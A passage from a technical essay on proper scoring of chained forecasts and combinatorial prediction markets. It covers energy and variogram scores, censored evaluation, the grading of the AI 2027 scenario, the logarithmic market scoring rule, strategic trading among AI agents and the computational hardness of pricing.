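Suppose the plan fails at stage two, so the outcome is (1,0,0). Its distances from the four possible endings are 1, 0, 1 and √2, and their average under the true joint forecast is 0.924. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, 0.464, gives an energy score of about 0.46. The variogram score uses the forecast probability that two stages have different results, which is 0.2 for stages one and two, 0.5 for one and three, and 0.3 for two and three. With equal weights, the score is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.98.

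We can compare the true forecast with two wrong ones. The first has the correct marginal probabilities (0.8, 0.6 and 0.3) but treats the stages as independent, so some of its samples pass stage three after failing stage one. The second links the stages correctly but gives stage one a 0.6 chance of success instead of 0.8.

| Forecast | Expected energy score | Expected variogram score |
|---|---|---|
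| True joint forecast | 0.464 | 0.620 |
| Stages treated as independent | 0.486 (5% worse) | 0.750 (21% worse) |
| Stage one at 0.6 | 0.506 (9% worse) | 0.644 (4% worse) |

The energy and variogram scores rank the two mistakes differently. A larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean that an evaluator will notice the mistake sooner, because the variogram score also varies more from plan to plan. Under either score, the gap between the independent forecast and the true one takes about 31 plans to reach twice its standard error. For the wrong stage-one probability, the gap takes about 73 plans under the energy score and 258 under the variogram score. Under the joint log score, it takes about 7 plans for the independent forecast and 74 for the wrong stage-one probability, so forecasters who can state probabilities should do so.

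The variogram score is also the same whether the plan fails at stage one or succeeds completely, because all three stages have the same result in both cases. A forecaster who gave failure at stage one a probability of 0.5 and overall success a probability of zero would get the same variogram score as the true forecast, however the plan ended.

### Wrong averages and wrong correlations

Pic and colleagues review earlier tests of these scores. Pinson and Tastu (2013) studied forecasts of two normally distributed quantities and found that the energy score responded more to a wrong mean than to a wrong variance or correlation. It also became worse at telling forecasts apart as the number of quantities grew. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) confirmed that it responds weakly to correlations in longer vectors. They proposed the variogram score to fix this, although that score can't detect a forecast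 that is too high by the same amount everywhere. They also suggested giving more weight to pairs that are likely to be closely linked, which in a chain would often mean neighbouring stages. The finance researcher Carol Alexander and colleagues later compared several scores. According to *Scoring rule nets* (Roordink and Hess, 2024), Alexander's team found that the variogram score is usually better at detecting wrong correlations, but that one score is rarely best in every setting.

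The choice of score reversed the result in a recent test of an AI forecaster. For *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, and drew 500 samples for each forecast. The model beat random draws from past years at every lead time from 2 to 12 weeks when scored one gauge at a time with the CRPS, but did worse than those draws at every lead time on the variogram score.

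Howard and Barnes then shuffled the samples separately at each gauge, which preserves each gauge's distribution but destroys the links between gauges. This barely changed the energy score but changed the variogram score a lot. Shuffling made the model's variogram score worse, so the model had learned something about how readings at different gauges vary together, but not accurately enough. In a simplified weather system, the shortfall persisted even with the equivalent of 170 years of training data. Simulations that used the system's own equations had a much smaller shortfall.

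The result comes from one small network and a toy weather system, so it is thin evidence about AI forecasters in general, but it does weaken a common diagnostic. A good energy score doesn't rule out errors in how a forecast links outcomes over time, even if a good CRPS combined with a poor energy score points to such errors, as *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) suggests. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) describes a more useful check, fitting the same model once with each score. If the two fits give different parameters, the model's assumptions about correlation are probably wrong.

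The expected energy score also depends on the number of samples. With *M* samples from a correct forecast, it is 1 + 1/*M* times that of the forecast itself. Using ten samples therefore raises it by 10%, about twice the increase from treating the plan's stages as independent. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes a correction for the CRPS, which replaces *M*² with *M*(*M* − 1) and removes this increase on average. The correction is safe only if the evaluator draws the samples. A forecaster who picks two samples by hand can submit one very low number and one very high one, and get a perfect corrected score of zero whenever the outcome lies between them.

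### Scoring quantities in order

Roordink and Hess propose a *conditional CRPS*, which extends stagewise scoring to quantities. For two quantities, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}\big(P(Y_1),y_1\big)+\mathrm{CRPS}\big(P(Y_2\mid Y_1=y_1),y_2\big).$$

The evaluator scores the forecast of the first quantity, then scores what the forecast implies about the second given the first one's actual value. The score is always proper. It is strictly proper if it includes a term for each quantity given all the earlier ones in some order, and the distributions are discrete or have densities. In a test on two normally distributed quantities, a version that scores each quantity given the other rose more than the log score or the energy score when the forecast correlation was wrong.

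For 0/1 stages, the CRPS is the Brier score, so the conditional CRPS taken in order is the stagewise Brier total and depends on the order in the same way. The conditional CRPS is also hard to use with samples. Probably none of 500 simulated budgets has exactly the first-year cost that occurred, so the samples don't directly show what the forecast implies about the second year given that cost. Roordink and Hess condition on at most one other quantity to save computation when training networks, but their proof of strict propriety doesn't cover that shortcut for three or more quantities.

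### Events that haven't happened yet

Forecasts of dates often need scoring before all the events have occurred. Scoring only the events that have occurred is a mistake because it favors forecasters who predict dates that are too early. Taggart and colleagues show this with 10,000 simulated products that fail at random times. After four months, about 21% had failed. On those products, a forecaster who systematically predicted failures too early had an average CRPS of 0.237 months. A forecaster with the same information and the correct probabilities did worse, at 0.315. Reviewing forecasts only after a disaster similarly favors forecasters who predicted one.

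The remedy is to score the forecast against the earlier of the event time and the evaluation time. Let *t* be the event time and *τ* the evaluation time. The evaluator replaces *t* with min(*t*, *τ*) and moves any forecast probability after *τ* onto *τ* itself. The CRPS then becomes

$$\int_0^{\tau}\big(F(s)-\mathbf 1\{t\le s\}\big)^2\,ds.$$

This adds up the Brier scores for whether the event has happened by each moment *s* up to *τ*, which the evaluator can already settle. Suppose a forecaster gives a drug a 0.2 chance of approval by the end of year one and 0.4 by the end of year two, and the evaluator checks only at year-end. If the drug hasn't been approved after two years, the loss is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. If it was approved during year two, the loss is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The forecast for year three onwards doesn't affect the loss yet.

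The method stays proper because the evaluator always observes the earlier of the two times, and a forecast of the event date implies exactly one forecast of that time. An honest date forecast therefore implies an honest forecast of the earlier time, which a proper score rewards. A strictly proper score also penalizes every dishonest forecast, except one that misstates the forecaster's beliefs only about what happens after *τ*. In the simulation, scoring at six months puts the correct forecaster ahead again, by 0.232 to 0.275. The log score also works if it treats all dates after *τ* as a single outcome, which makes it a censored likelihood score.

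The event may also never happen, in which case *F* levels off below 1. This suits chains, where a plan that fails at stage one never completes stage three. Taggart and colleagues assume an evaluation time fixed in advance, whereas the time left for stage two depends on how long stage one took. But everyone knows when stage one finished before stage two begins, so an evaluator who scores stage by stage can use the remaining time as the new limit without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

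Rankings can still change with the evaluation time. In the simulation, one forecaster had detailed information but always expected failures too late, and another had less information but used it correctly. The first forecaster scored better at six months (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better) but worse at twelve (0.943 against 0.920). An evaluator should therefore choose the evaluation time before seeing any results.

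An expected date can't be scored properly in this way. Two forecasts might agree on everything up to *τ* but disagree about how much later the event could happen. Their expected dates would then differ, but nothing that happens before *τ* could show which is right. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem, so it is better to ask an AI system for the median date of a milestone than for the expected date.

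The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, has used the method to compare two flood forecasting systems. It issued forecasts 665 times, and in over 81% of those cases the river stayed below the minor flood level for the seven days covered. The system with 12 simulated futures did better than the one with 32, with an average loss of 3.29 hours compared with 3.74.

### A detailed story is almost certainly wrong

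Many of the best-known forecasts about AI are stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company from clumsy AI agents in 2025 to superhuman AI in 2027. It has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and one in which they slow down. The goal stated in the foreword is predictive accuracy.

Even a very good story of this kind is unlikely to come true in full. If it makes thirty claims and each has a 0.9 chance of being true given the earlier ones, all thirty come true only 4% of the time. The most likely story can also be misleading. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gives an example in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least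 once in two years. Lifland thinks the scenario probably had too few such surprises.

Marking each claim true or false is not a proper way to score a story. A writer scored on the share of claims that come true does best by filling the story with safe claims and taking the likelier side of every question. Someone who gives a claim a 0.51 chance would write the same sentence as someone who gives it 0.99. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. That record would be respectable if the typical prediction was made with 50% confidence, but very poor if it was made with 90% confidence.

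Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, used a more informative method. For each quantity in the scenario, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the prediction. In February 2026, they estimated the overall pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted, and in July they raised this to roughly 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative claims to be on schedule.

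This method measures how far off a claim was, but the grade depends on choices the authors made after seeing the results. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating each claim separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, prefers categories because 7 of the 15 claims were about computing power. That reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the group had stated it in advance. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the authors compared it with a typical run of their forecasting model or with the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

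Later evidence can also change the starting point. After the scenario came out, a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, led the forecasters to lower their estimate of how much AI had been helping programmers in early 2025. This lowered the scenario's grade, and one of them wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that the new grade was arguably too harsh. By November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by an amount the scenario had placed five months later, so the same scenario can look too slow on this measure and too fast on the earlier one.

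A pace of 65% is also not a score, because the story doesn't include its authors' uncertainty. That pace would be a fair result for someone who expected 60% to 140%, but a poor one for someone who expected 90% to 110%. The authors' actual forecasts covered a wider range of dates than the story. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They had chosen 2027 as roughly the most likely single year. Both thought reality would probably run behind the story, so a pace below 100% isn't evidence against their actual forecasts.

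To be scorable, the scenario would have needed a probability for each claim, given the story up to that point, and a range of percentiles for each quantity. It would also have needed to specify in advance which data would settle each claim, on what date, and how much the claim would count towards the score. Each fork, including the one between the two endings, would have needed probabilities, and the main branches left out of the story would have needed forecasts too. Without those forecasts, an evaluator would have to leave most of the later claims unscored once events departed from the story. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar complaint about a company's forecast, asking for more precise claims and for predictions about what should happen along the way.

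Comparing the scenario with a reference forecast would also help. The scenario had AI systems scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. That miss looks less bad given that respondents to the survey analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were also too optimistic, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the real figure was 81%.

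AI systems could make stories easier to score because they can write hundreds of them. An evaluator could extract the same dates, quantities and yes/no facts from every story, then treat the stories as samples and apply the energy and variogram scores. With only one story, the energy score is its distance from what happened, which rewards the most central story over a representative one. For the three-stage plan, the best single story is that the plan fails at stage three, although the chance of that is only 0.3.

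### Forecasts that run as programs

A forecaster can also submit a program that makes forecasts on request. For example, the program might take an interest rate and an unemployment rate and return a distribution for inflation in any future month. When the month comes, the evaluator enters the actual rates and scores the result. For a long chain, the evaluator can run the program only at the points that events reach, so nobody has to write out the whole tree of conditional forecasts. The evaluator also draws the samples, which prevents the trick with two extreme numbers.

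If the evaluator enters the actual interest rate, the score measures only how well the program predicts inflation given that rate. A program that forecasts interest rates very badly could still score well, so a score for the whole chain has to include those forecasts. The evaluator must also choose the queries by a fixed rule, keep an unchanged copy of the code and stop the program from looking up the answers.

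The AI Futures Project has a program of this kind, which simulates the automation of AI research. In August 2026, the version with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred a speed-up of 1.7 times from a report by METR. If that estimate is correct, the forecast gets a log score below −3.2, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. But METR's own estimate of how much faster progress had become at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Evaluators of such forecasts need to agree beforehand on whose estimate will count.

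A program can also produce conditional forecasts that nobody requested in advance. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole team of human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date was later. Both forecasts rely on a small, extreme fraction of the runs from a model that had just made a poor prediction.

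The model has also changed often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the length of task that an AI would need to complete before it could automate coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. By August, the forecasting model was combining three methods, with weights that each author chose. An evaluator would have to score each dated version on the questions it answered at the time. The authors also adjust the model's output by judgement. In January 2026, Lifland's own median date for automated coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. Scoring both dates would show whether his adjustments help.

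## How can one market maker price every combination of events?

Different forecasters may understand different parts of a chain. One AI system might forecast drug trials well and another regulators' decisions, so a single joint forecast has to combine the two. Averaging their probabilities works badly because it can link events that every forecaster treats as independent. Suppose two forecasters treat events A and B as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. The average probability is 0.5 for each event and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 for both together. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the averaged forecast links them strongly.

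Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, cites a theorem that any formula for combining forecasts will copy one of the forecasters if it meets two of three reasonable requirements. The first is to preserve any independence that all the forecasters agree on. The second is to give the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after the forecasts are combined, and the third is to give the same answer whether someone drops a variable before or after that step.

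A betting market avoids this by letting people see each other's bets and respond. But a bettor needs someone to bet against. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will take the other side. A market with 1,024 branches would have this problem on almost every branch. Hanson's solution is a *market scoring rule*, an automated market maker that always offers a price on every branch.

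### Paying for the improvement

The market maker starts with a joint forecast $r_0$. Traders arrive one at a time, and each may replace any part of the current forecast. If outcome *i* then happens, the trader who changed $r_{t-1}$ into $r_t$ receives

$$s_i(r_t)-s_i(r_{t-1}),$$

where *s* is a proper score written as a reward. The trader can't alter the second term, so an honest report still has the best expected payoff. A trader who changes nothing gets zero, and under a strictly proper score anyone who disagrees with the current forecast expects a profit from correcting it.

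Suppose the market maker pays each trader 100 times the change they make in the log score. The forecast for an event starts at 0.5, one trader raises it to 0.8, another lowers it to 0.6, and the event happens. The first trader gains 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 and the second loses 100 ln(0.8/0.6) = 28.8. The patron, who funds the market, pays the difference of 18.2, which equals 100 ln(0.6/0.5). The intermediate forecasts always cancel, so if outcome $i$ happens, the patron pays $s_i(r_T)-s_i(r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the initial forecast and $r_T$ is the last. For a given overall change in the forecast, the patron therefore pays the same amount however many traders contribute to it.

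### The logarithmic market maker

With the score $s_i(r)=b\ln r_i$, this becomes the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, or LMSR. It can also sell shares. A share in outcome *i* pays 1 if *i* happens and nothing otherwise. If traders hold $q_i$ shares in each outcome, the market maker keeps track of the cost function

$$C(q)=b\ln\sum_j e^{q_j/b},$$

and charges a trader who changes the holdings from *q* to *q*′ the amount *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*). The price of a tiny purchase is

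$$p_i=\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

The prices are positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Taking logs gives $q_i=C(q)+b\ln p_i$. If outcome *i* happens, the trader's profit is the number of extra shares in *i* minus the charge, which is

$$(q_i'-q_i)-\big(C(q')-C(q)\big)=b\ln\frac{p_i'}{p_i}.$$

Buying shares is therefore the same transaction as replacing a forecast. With *b* = 100, a trader who moves a yes/no event from 0.5 to 0.6 buys 40.5 shares for 22.3, an average of 0.55 per share.

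The patron chooses *b*, which sets the size of the rewards and how far prices move. If *b* were 10, the same purchase of 40.5 shares would raise the price to 0.98. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call the choice of *b* more art than science.

The patron loses most if the final report gives probability 1 to the outcome that happens. If all *m* outcomes started at 1/*m*, that loss is *b* ln *m*. Two yes/no events have four combinations, so covering all of them costs at most *b* ln 4. Separate markets on the two events would cost at most *b* ln 2 each, and 2*b* ln 2 is the same amount, 138.6 when *b* = 100. Prices on how the events are linked come free. For ten events the maximum is 693 either way, even though the joint market has 1,024 prices to maintain. (Computing those prices can be very hard, which is a separate problem.)

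If the opening forecast isn't uniform, the joint market can cost the patron less than separate markets. A patron who opens with honest beliefs, and whose traders eventually become certain of the outcome, expects to lose *b* times the entropy of the opening forecast, which is 137 for the three-stage plan. With separate markets on whether each stage succeeds, opened at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected loss would be 178, because a failure at stage one settles all three and the patron pays for the same information more than once.

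The quadratic score lowers the expected cost further, to at most *b* however many events there are, but it does so by paying traders less. In a quadratic market on ten independent events that all start at 0.5, moving one event to 0.8 earns 1/512 of what the same move would earn in a market on that event alone, whereas under the LMSR it earns the same in both.

### A bet on one event given another

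Suppose the four combinations of A and B start at 0.25 each, *b* is 100, and a trader thinks B has a 0.8 chance if A happens but has no opinion about A. The trader raises *P*(B given A) from 0.5 to 0.8, which changes the probability that both happen to 0.4 and the probability that only A happens to 0.1. The trader gains 100 ln(0.4/0.25) = 47 if both happen, loses 100 ln(0.25/0.1) = 92 if only A happens, and neither gains nor loses if A doesn't happen. *P*(A) is still 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

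This market applies the called-off rule. The trader expects to earn 19.3 if A happens, and 0.8 is the best report no matter how likely A is.

Suppose the market maker uses the quadratic score instead, $2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2$. If the trader makes the same change and leaves *P*(A) at 0.5, the sum of squares rises from 0.25 to 0.295. That sum is subtracted from every outcome's score, so the trader loses 0.045 if A doesn't happen, even though the bet should then be called off.

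To keep the payoff at zero when A fails, something else has to move. Write *a* for the new probability of A. The combinations then have probabilities 0.8*a*, 0.2*a*, and (1 − *a*)/2 for each of the two without A. The score when A fails has to stay at its opening value of 0.25, so

$$(1-a)-0.68a^2-\tfrac12(1-a)^2=0.5-1.18a^2=0.25,$$

which gives *a* = 0.46. The market now gives A a lower probability, though the trader said nothing about A.

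| Combination | Opening price | Price after the log bet | Payoff, log | Price after the quadratic bet | Payoff, quadratic (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.40 | +47.0 | 0.368 | +19.7 |
| A without B | 0.25 | 0.10 | −91.6 | 0.092 | −35.6 |
| B without A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.270 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.270 | 0 |
| *P*(A) | 0.50 | 0.50 | | 0.46 | |

Someone who knows that A has a 0.5 chance can then profit by moving its price back to 0.5, and the patron pays for correcting an error that no trader made. One such error is small, but in a market where thousands of specialists bet on thousands of links, the errors would distort the prices of events whose specialists had not traded.

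### What the logarithm leaves alone

Hanson's 2007 theorem has two halves. The first is that a bet on B given A under the LMSR preserves *P*(A) and, for any third event C, the probability of C given A and B, given A without B, and given that A fails. The payoff formula nearly proves this by itself. If a trader's payoff in outcome *i* is $x_i$, the new price is

$$p_i'=p_i\,e^{x_i/b}.$$

The payoff is zero in outcomes where A fails, so those prices and their sum don't change. The payoff is the same in every outcome where A and B both happen, so the market maker multiplies all those prices by one factor, and C's share of their sum stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the outcomes where A happens but B doesn't.

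The second half of the theorem is that, with at least three possible outcomes, no other market scoring rule always preserves *P*(A). Hanson considers a bet between two outcomes and requires all other prices to stay fixed. Prices must then respond to trades according to the differential equation that defines the exponential formula above, with a constant *b*.

The theorem also covers conditional independence. Suppose the market's prices imply that Wednesday's rain depends on Monday's only through Tuesday's. A bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday may change the price of rain on Wednesday, but it won't create a direct link between Monday and Wednesday. This makes the market easier to use, because people often know which events directly affect each other long before they can put numbers on those effects, and they don't have to restore these relationships after every trade.

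In the three-stage plan, a specialist might raise the forecast chance of passing stage two, if the plan reaches it, from 0.75 to 0.9. With *b* = 100, the specialist gains 18.2 if the plan passes stage two, regardless of what happens at stage three, loses 91.6 if it fails at stage two, and neither gains nor loses if it fails at stage one. The forecasts for stage one (0.8) and stage three (0.5, if reached) don't change, while the price of overall success rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

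The protection only covers bets that name their condition. If the specialist raises the marginal probability of passing stage two from 0.6 to 0.7, the market maker scales down the probabilities of failing at stage one and failing at stage two, and the price of passing stage one rises from 0.8 to 0.85. That change makes sense if the specialist has evidence about the marginal probability, but it is a mistake if the specialist only meant that stage two was easier than people thought. An interface for AI forecasters should therefore ask which conditional probability a system wants to change, rather than accept any share purchase.

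### AI forecasters taking turns

An AI system can take part without dealing in shares. The evaluator can show it the current joint forecast, ask for a revised conditional probability, and later pay it the change in log score. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) also has participants report probabilities this way, but for questions that nobody can settle, it replaces the outcome with a reference prediction. That might suit branches that never occur, though the quality of the payments would then depend on the quality of the reference prediction.

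Payment by improvement is a poor measure of individual skill. If two identical systems report one after the other, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none. This suits a patron, who shouldn't pay twice for the same information, but it makes rankings depend on who reports first, so a benchmark would have to repeat the exercise in many random orders. *Foresight Arena* (2026) instead compares each agent's forecast with the market price at the deadline, and its agents never trade. Identical agents then get identical scores, but a patron who paid by those scores would pay for every copy.

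Copies also weaken the combined forecast. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model agents took turns trading in an LMSR market and carried their winnings over through 50 questions. All ten were right, or all ten wrong, more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. By the usual formula for averaging, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

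The most informative test so far examined whether AI agents can learn from each other's trades. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three agents private facts about a company's sales in three countries and let them trade on whether its profits would pass a target. The answer to each sales question was equally likely to be yes or no. The market was an LMSR with *b* = 100, and in every version the three agents' combined facts determined whether profits would pass the target.

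In the version labelled hard, each agent knew about one country, and the company needed all three countries to be yes, which they were. Agent 1 should move the price to 0.25, because the other two countries are both yes a quarter of the time. Agent 2 should infer from the nonzero price that agent 1's country is a yes, and move the price to 0.5. Agent 3 should make the same inference about the first two countries and move the price to 1.

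In the hardest version, each agent knew about two of the three countries, with a different one missing for each agent, and the target required exactly two yeses. All three were again yes, so the correct final price was 0. Agents 1 and 2 each saw two yeses and could only set the price at 0.5. Agent 3 had to reason from agent 2's failure to move the price. If the country unknown to agent 3 had been a no, agent 2 would have seen one yes and one no. Agent 2 would also have known that its own unknown country was a yes, because agent 1 would have moved the price to 0 after seeing two noes. Agent 2 would therefore have moved the price to 1. The price stayed at 0.5, so agent 3 could infer that all three were yes.

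In the first wave, twelve teams drawn from eight fairly small models produced 1,772 markets. The median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the hard version, and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than guessing. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions, but in the hardest the change was mostly from confident errors to prices near 0.5. Longer markets didn't help, and neither did letting the agents post public comments. People in similar experiments also tend to manage about two steps of such reasoning, so the limit is hardly unique to AI, and newer models may get further.

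### When it pays to wait

The proof that honest reporting is a trader's best choice applies to each report in isolation. A trader who will return later also cares how the report affects everyone who trades in between, and may prefer to hide information or bluff.

Suppose a product launches only if it passes two independent tests, each with a 0.5 chance. Alice knows the result of the first and Bob the result of the second. A market on the launch opens at 0.25 with *b* = 100. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice trades honestly on her first turn, her expected profit is 21.6 and Bob's is 34.7. If she waits until her second turn, and Bob knows she is waiting, her expected profit rises to 34.7 and Bob's falls to 21.6, because her information is worth more after he has revealed his.

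The reverse happens when traders hold overlapping evidence, and each does better by trading first. If Alice and Bob each have a reading of the same yes/no fact that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then whoever trades first expects to earn 19.3 and whoever trades second expects to earn 12.6.

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) proves that both patterns are general in the LMSR. If the signals are independent once the true answer is known, as with the two readings, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium. If the signals are simply independent, as with the two tests, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium outside some degenerate cases, and when trading never ends, no equilibrium reveals everything within a finite number of trades. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extends this to other market scoring rules, showing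 that traders rush when each piece of information is worth less alongside the others and delay as long as possible when it is worth more.

Chains often fall into the second category because overall success needs every stage, but the problem arises partly from betting only on overall success. If the market for the two tests covers every combination of results, Alice can bet directly on the first test and Bob on the second. Each then earns 69.3 no matter when they trade, so Alice gains nothing by waiting. The same change would make Galanis's hardest puzzle easy, since the agents could bet on the sales figures instead of deducing them from each other's silence. However, someone has to verify each test result or sales figure, and the patron's cost for the two tests rises from an expected 56 to 139.

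Where that isn't possible, the organiser can shrink *b*, and with it the rewards, over time, as Chen and colleagues suggest. In the launch market, Alice no longer gains by staying silent on her first turn once rewards on her second are below about 62% of those on her first. With such discounting, the price always approaches the one that full information would give, though traders may still distort their early reports.

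Giving each trader only one turn is simpler. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) lists this among its conditions for honesty, along with a fixed order and no influence on other traders except through the report. An evaluator can impose these conditions more easily on AI agents than on people, by calling each model once and preventing communication between models. However, a developer who enters two copies of a model still gets two turns.

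Economists have proved that even when strategic traders take repeated turns, all their information reaches the price in equilibrium if the question is "separable". A question is separable, roughly, if someone has a reason to move the price whenever the traders' information leaves the answer open. Galanis used only separable questions, so strategic concealment by perfect reasoners can't explain the failures. The agents weren't good strategists either. They hid information in 99% of markets, but telling them to plan ahead changed nothing. They also became more candid in rounds 3 and 6 of nine-round markets, as if trading were about to end, then hid information again.

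### Small budgets and cautious traders

A trader must be able to cover the worst possible loss. The conditional bet in the example needs 92 in reserve, so a trader with only 50 can raise *P*(B given A) to 0.70 but not to 0.8. In a market on a single yes/no event, limited funds do little harm because the price still moves directly towards the trader's belief.

With more outcomes, a small budget distorts a trader's report. Under the LMSR with *b* = 100, a trader with a budget of 50 can't push any price below $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of its previous value. If four combinations each start at 0.25, the floor is 0.152. Suppose a trader believes 0.7 for both A and B, 0.2 for A alone, 0.05 for B alone and 0.05 for neither. The best report the trader can afford is about 0.542, 0.155, 0.152 and 0.152. Another trader with the same budget, who believes 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02, makes exactly the same report.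 Observers therefore can't tell from the prices that the first trader gives B a 0.5 chance if A fails, while the second gives it 0.8.

*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) proves that, under mild conditions, no market scoring rule for three or more outcomes always leads a trader with a limited budget to move the market's forecast in a straight line towards their belief. This holds even for two yes/no events that everyone agrees are independent. The paper proposes an alternative in which the trader reports a belief and makes a deposit, and the mechanism moves the forecast along that line as far as the deposit allows. The trader then does best by reporting their true belief and depositing their full budget.

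Risk aversion has a milder effect in a yes/no market, where cautious traders stop before the price reaches the probability they believe. For example, suppose the price is 0.5, *b* is 100, and a trader who believes 0.8 values money by its logarithm, a standard model of caution. With a total wealth of 100, this trader moves the price only to 0.66. With 1,000, they would move it to 0.78. Later traders can move the price the rest of the way if they work out why the first one stopped. Chen and Pennock report a proof that, under certain conditions, the price eventually reflects everyone's information if at least one trader is neutral about risk.

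Paying a single forecaster in lottery tickets, where a better score gives a higher chance of winning one fixed prize, removes the effect of risk aversion. For markets, however, Fortnow and Sami cite a proof that under any mechanism that works for every degree of risk aversion, expected profits must shrink exponentially as the number of traders grows.

AI agents can act risk-averse even though they have no savings to protect. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agents told to have a low risk tolerance put most or all of their money elsewhere and rarely traded. An evaluator who wants prices to match the agents' beliefs should tell them to maximize expected profit and give them budgets large enough to move prices to the probabilities they believe.

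## Can combinatorial markets be computed, and how well have they worked?

A market maker that prices every combination of events has to keep all those prices up to date. For ten yes/no events, a computer can list all 1,024 combinations. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that this soon stops working as the number of events grows. Twenty events have over a million combinations, 30 have over a billion, and 40 have over a trillion.

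### Why pricing is hard

There may be a faster method than listing, but probably not one that is fast in every case. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Many problems in computing are about whether a solution exists, such as whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many of these colourings there are. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody has found a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

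*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) proves that computing LMSR prices is #P-hard even if the market sells only very simple bets, such as contracts that pay out if at least one of two named outcomes occurs. The proof shows that a trader could use the prices to count solutions.

Three events, A, B and C, have eight possible combinations, which start out equally likely. A trader wants to know how many of them satisfy both "A or B" and "B or C". Each combination starts with a weight of 1, and a contract's price is the share of the total weight held by the combinations in which it pays. Buying a contract multiplies the weights of those combinations. The trader buys enough of "A or B" to multiply them by 8, then does the same for "B or C" (208 shares of each when *b* = 100). Five combinations satisfy both conditions and now weigh 64 each, two satisfy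 only one and weigh 8 each, and one satisfies neither and still weighs 1. The total weight is 337. Dividing it by 64 and dropping the remainder gives 5, the number of combinations that satisfy both conditions.

The trader can work out this total from the prices. After the first purchase, the total is 50, because six combinations have weight 8 and two have weight 1. The second purchase raises the price of "B or C" from 0.82 to 0.973, so the new total is 50 × 8 × 0.82/0.973 = 337. The same method works for any number of events and conditions, so a market maker that could always quote these prices quickly could also solve a #P-hard counting problem quickly.

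The difficulty comes from having to offer a price on every possible bet. Chen and colleagues also consider bets of the form "horse A finishes in position N". A computer can quickly match traders who want opposite sides of such bets, but computing the LMSR prices is #P-hard.

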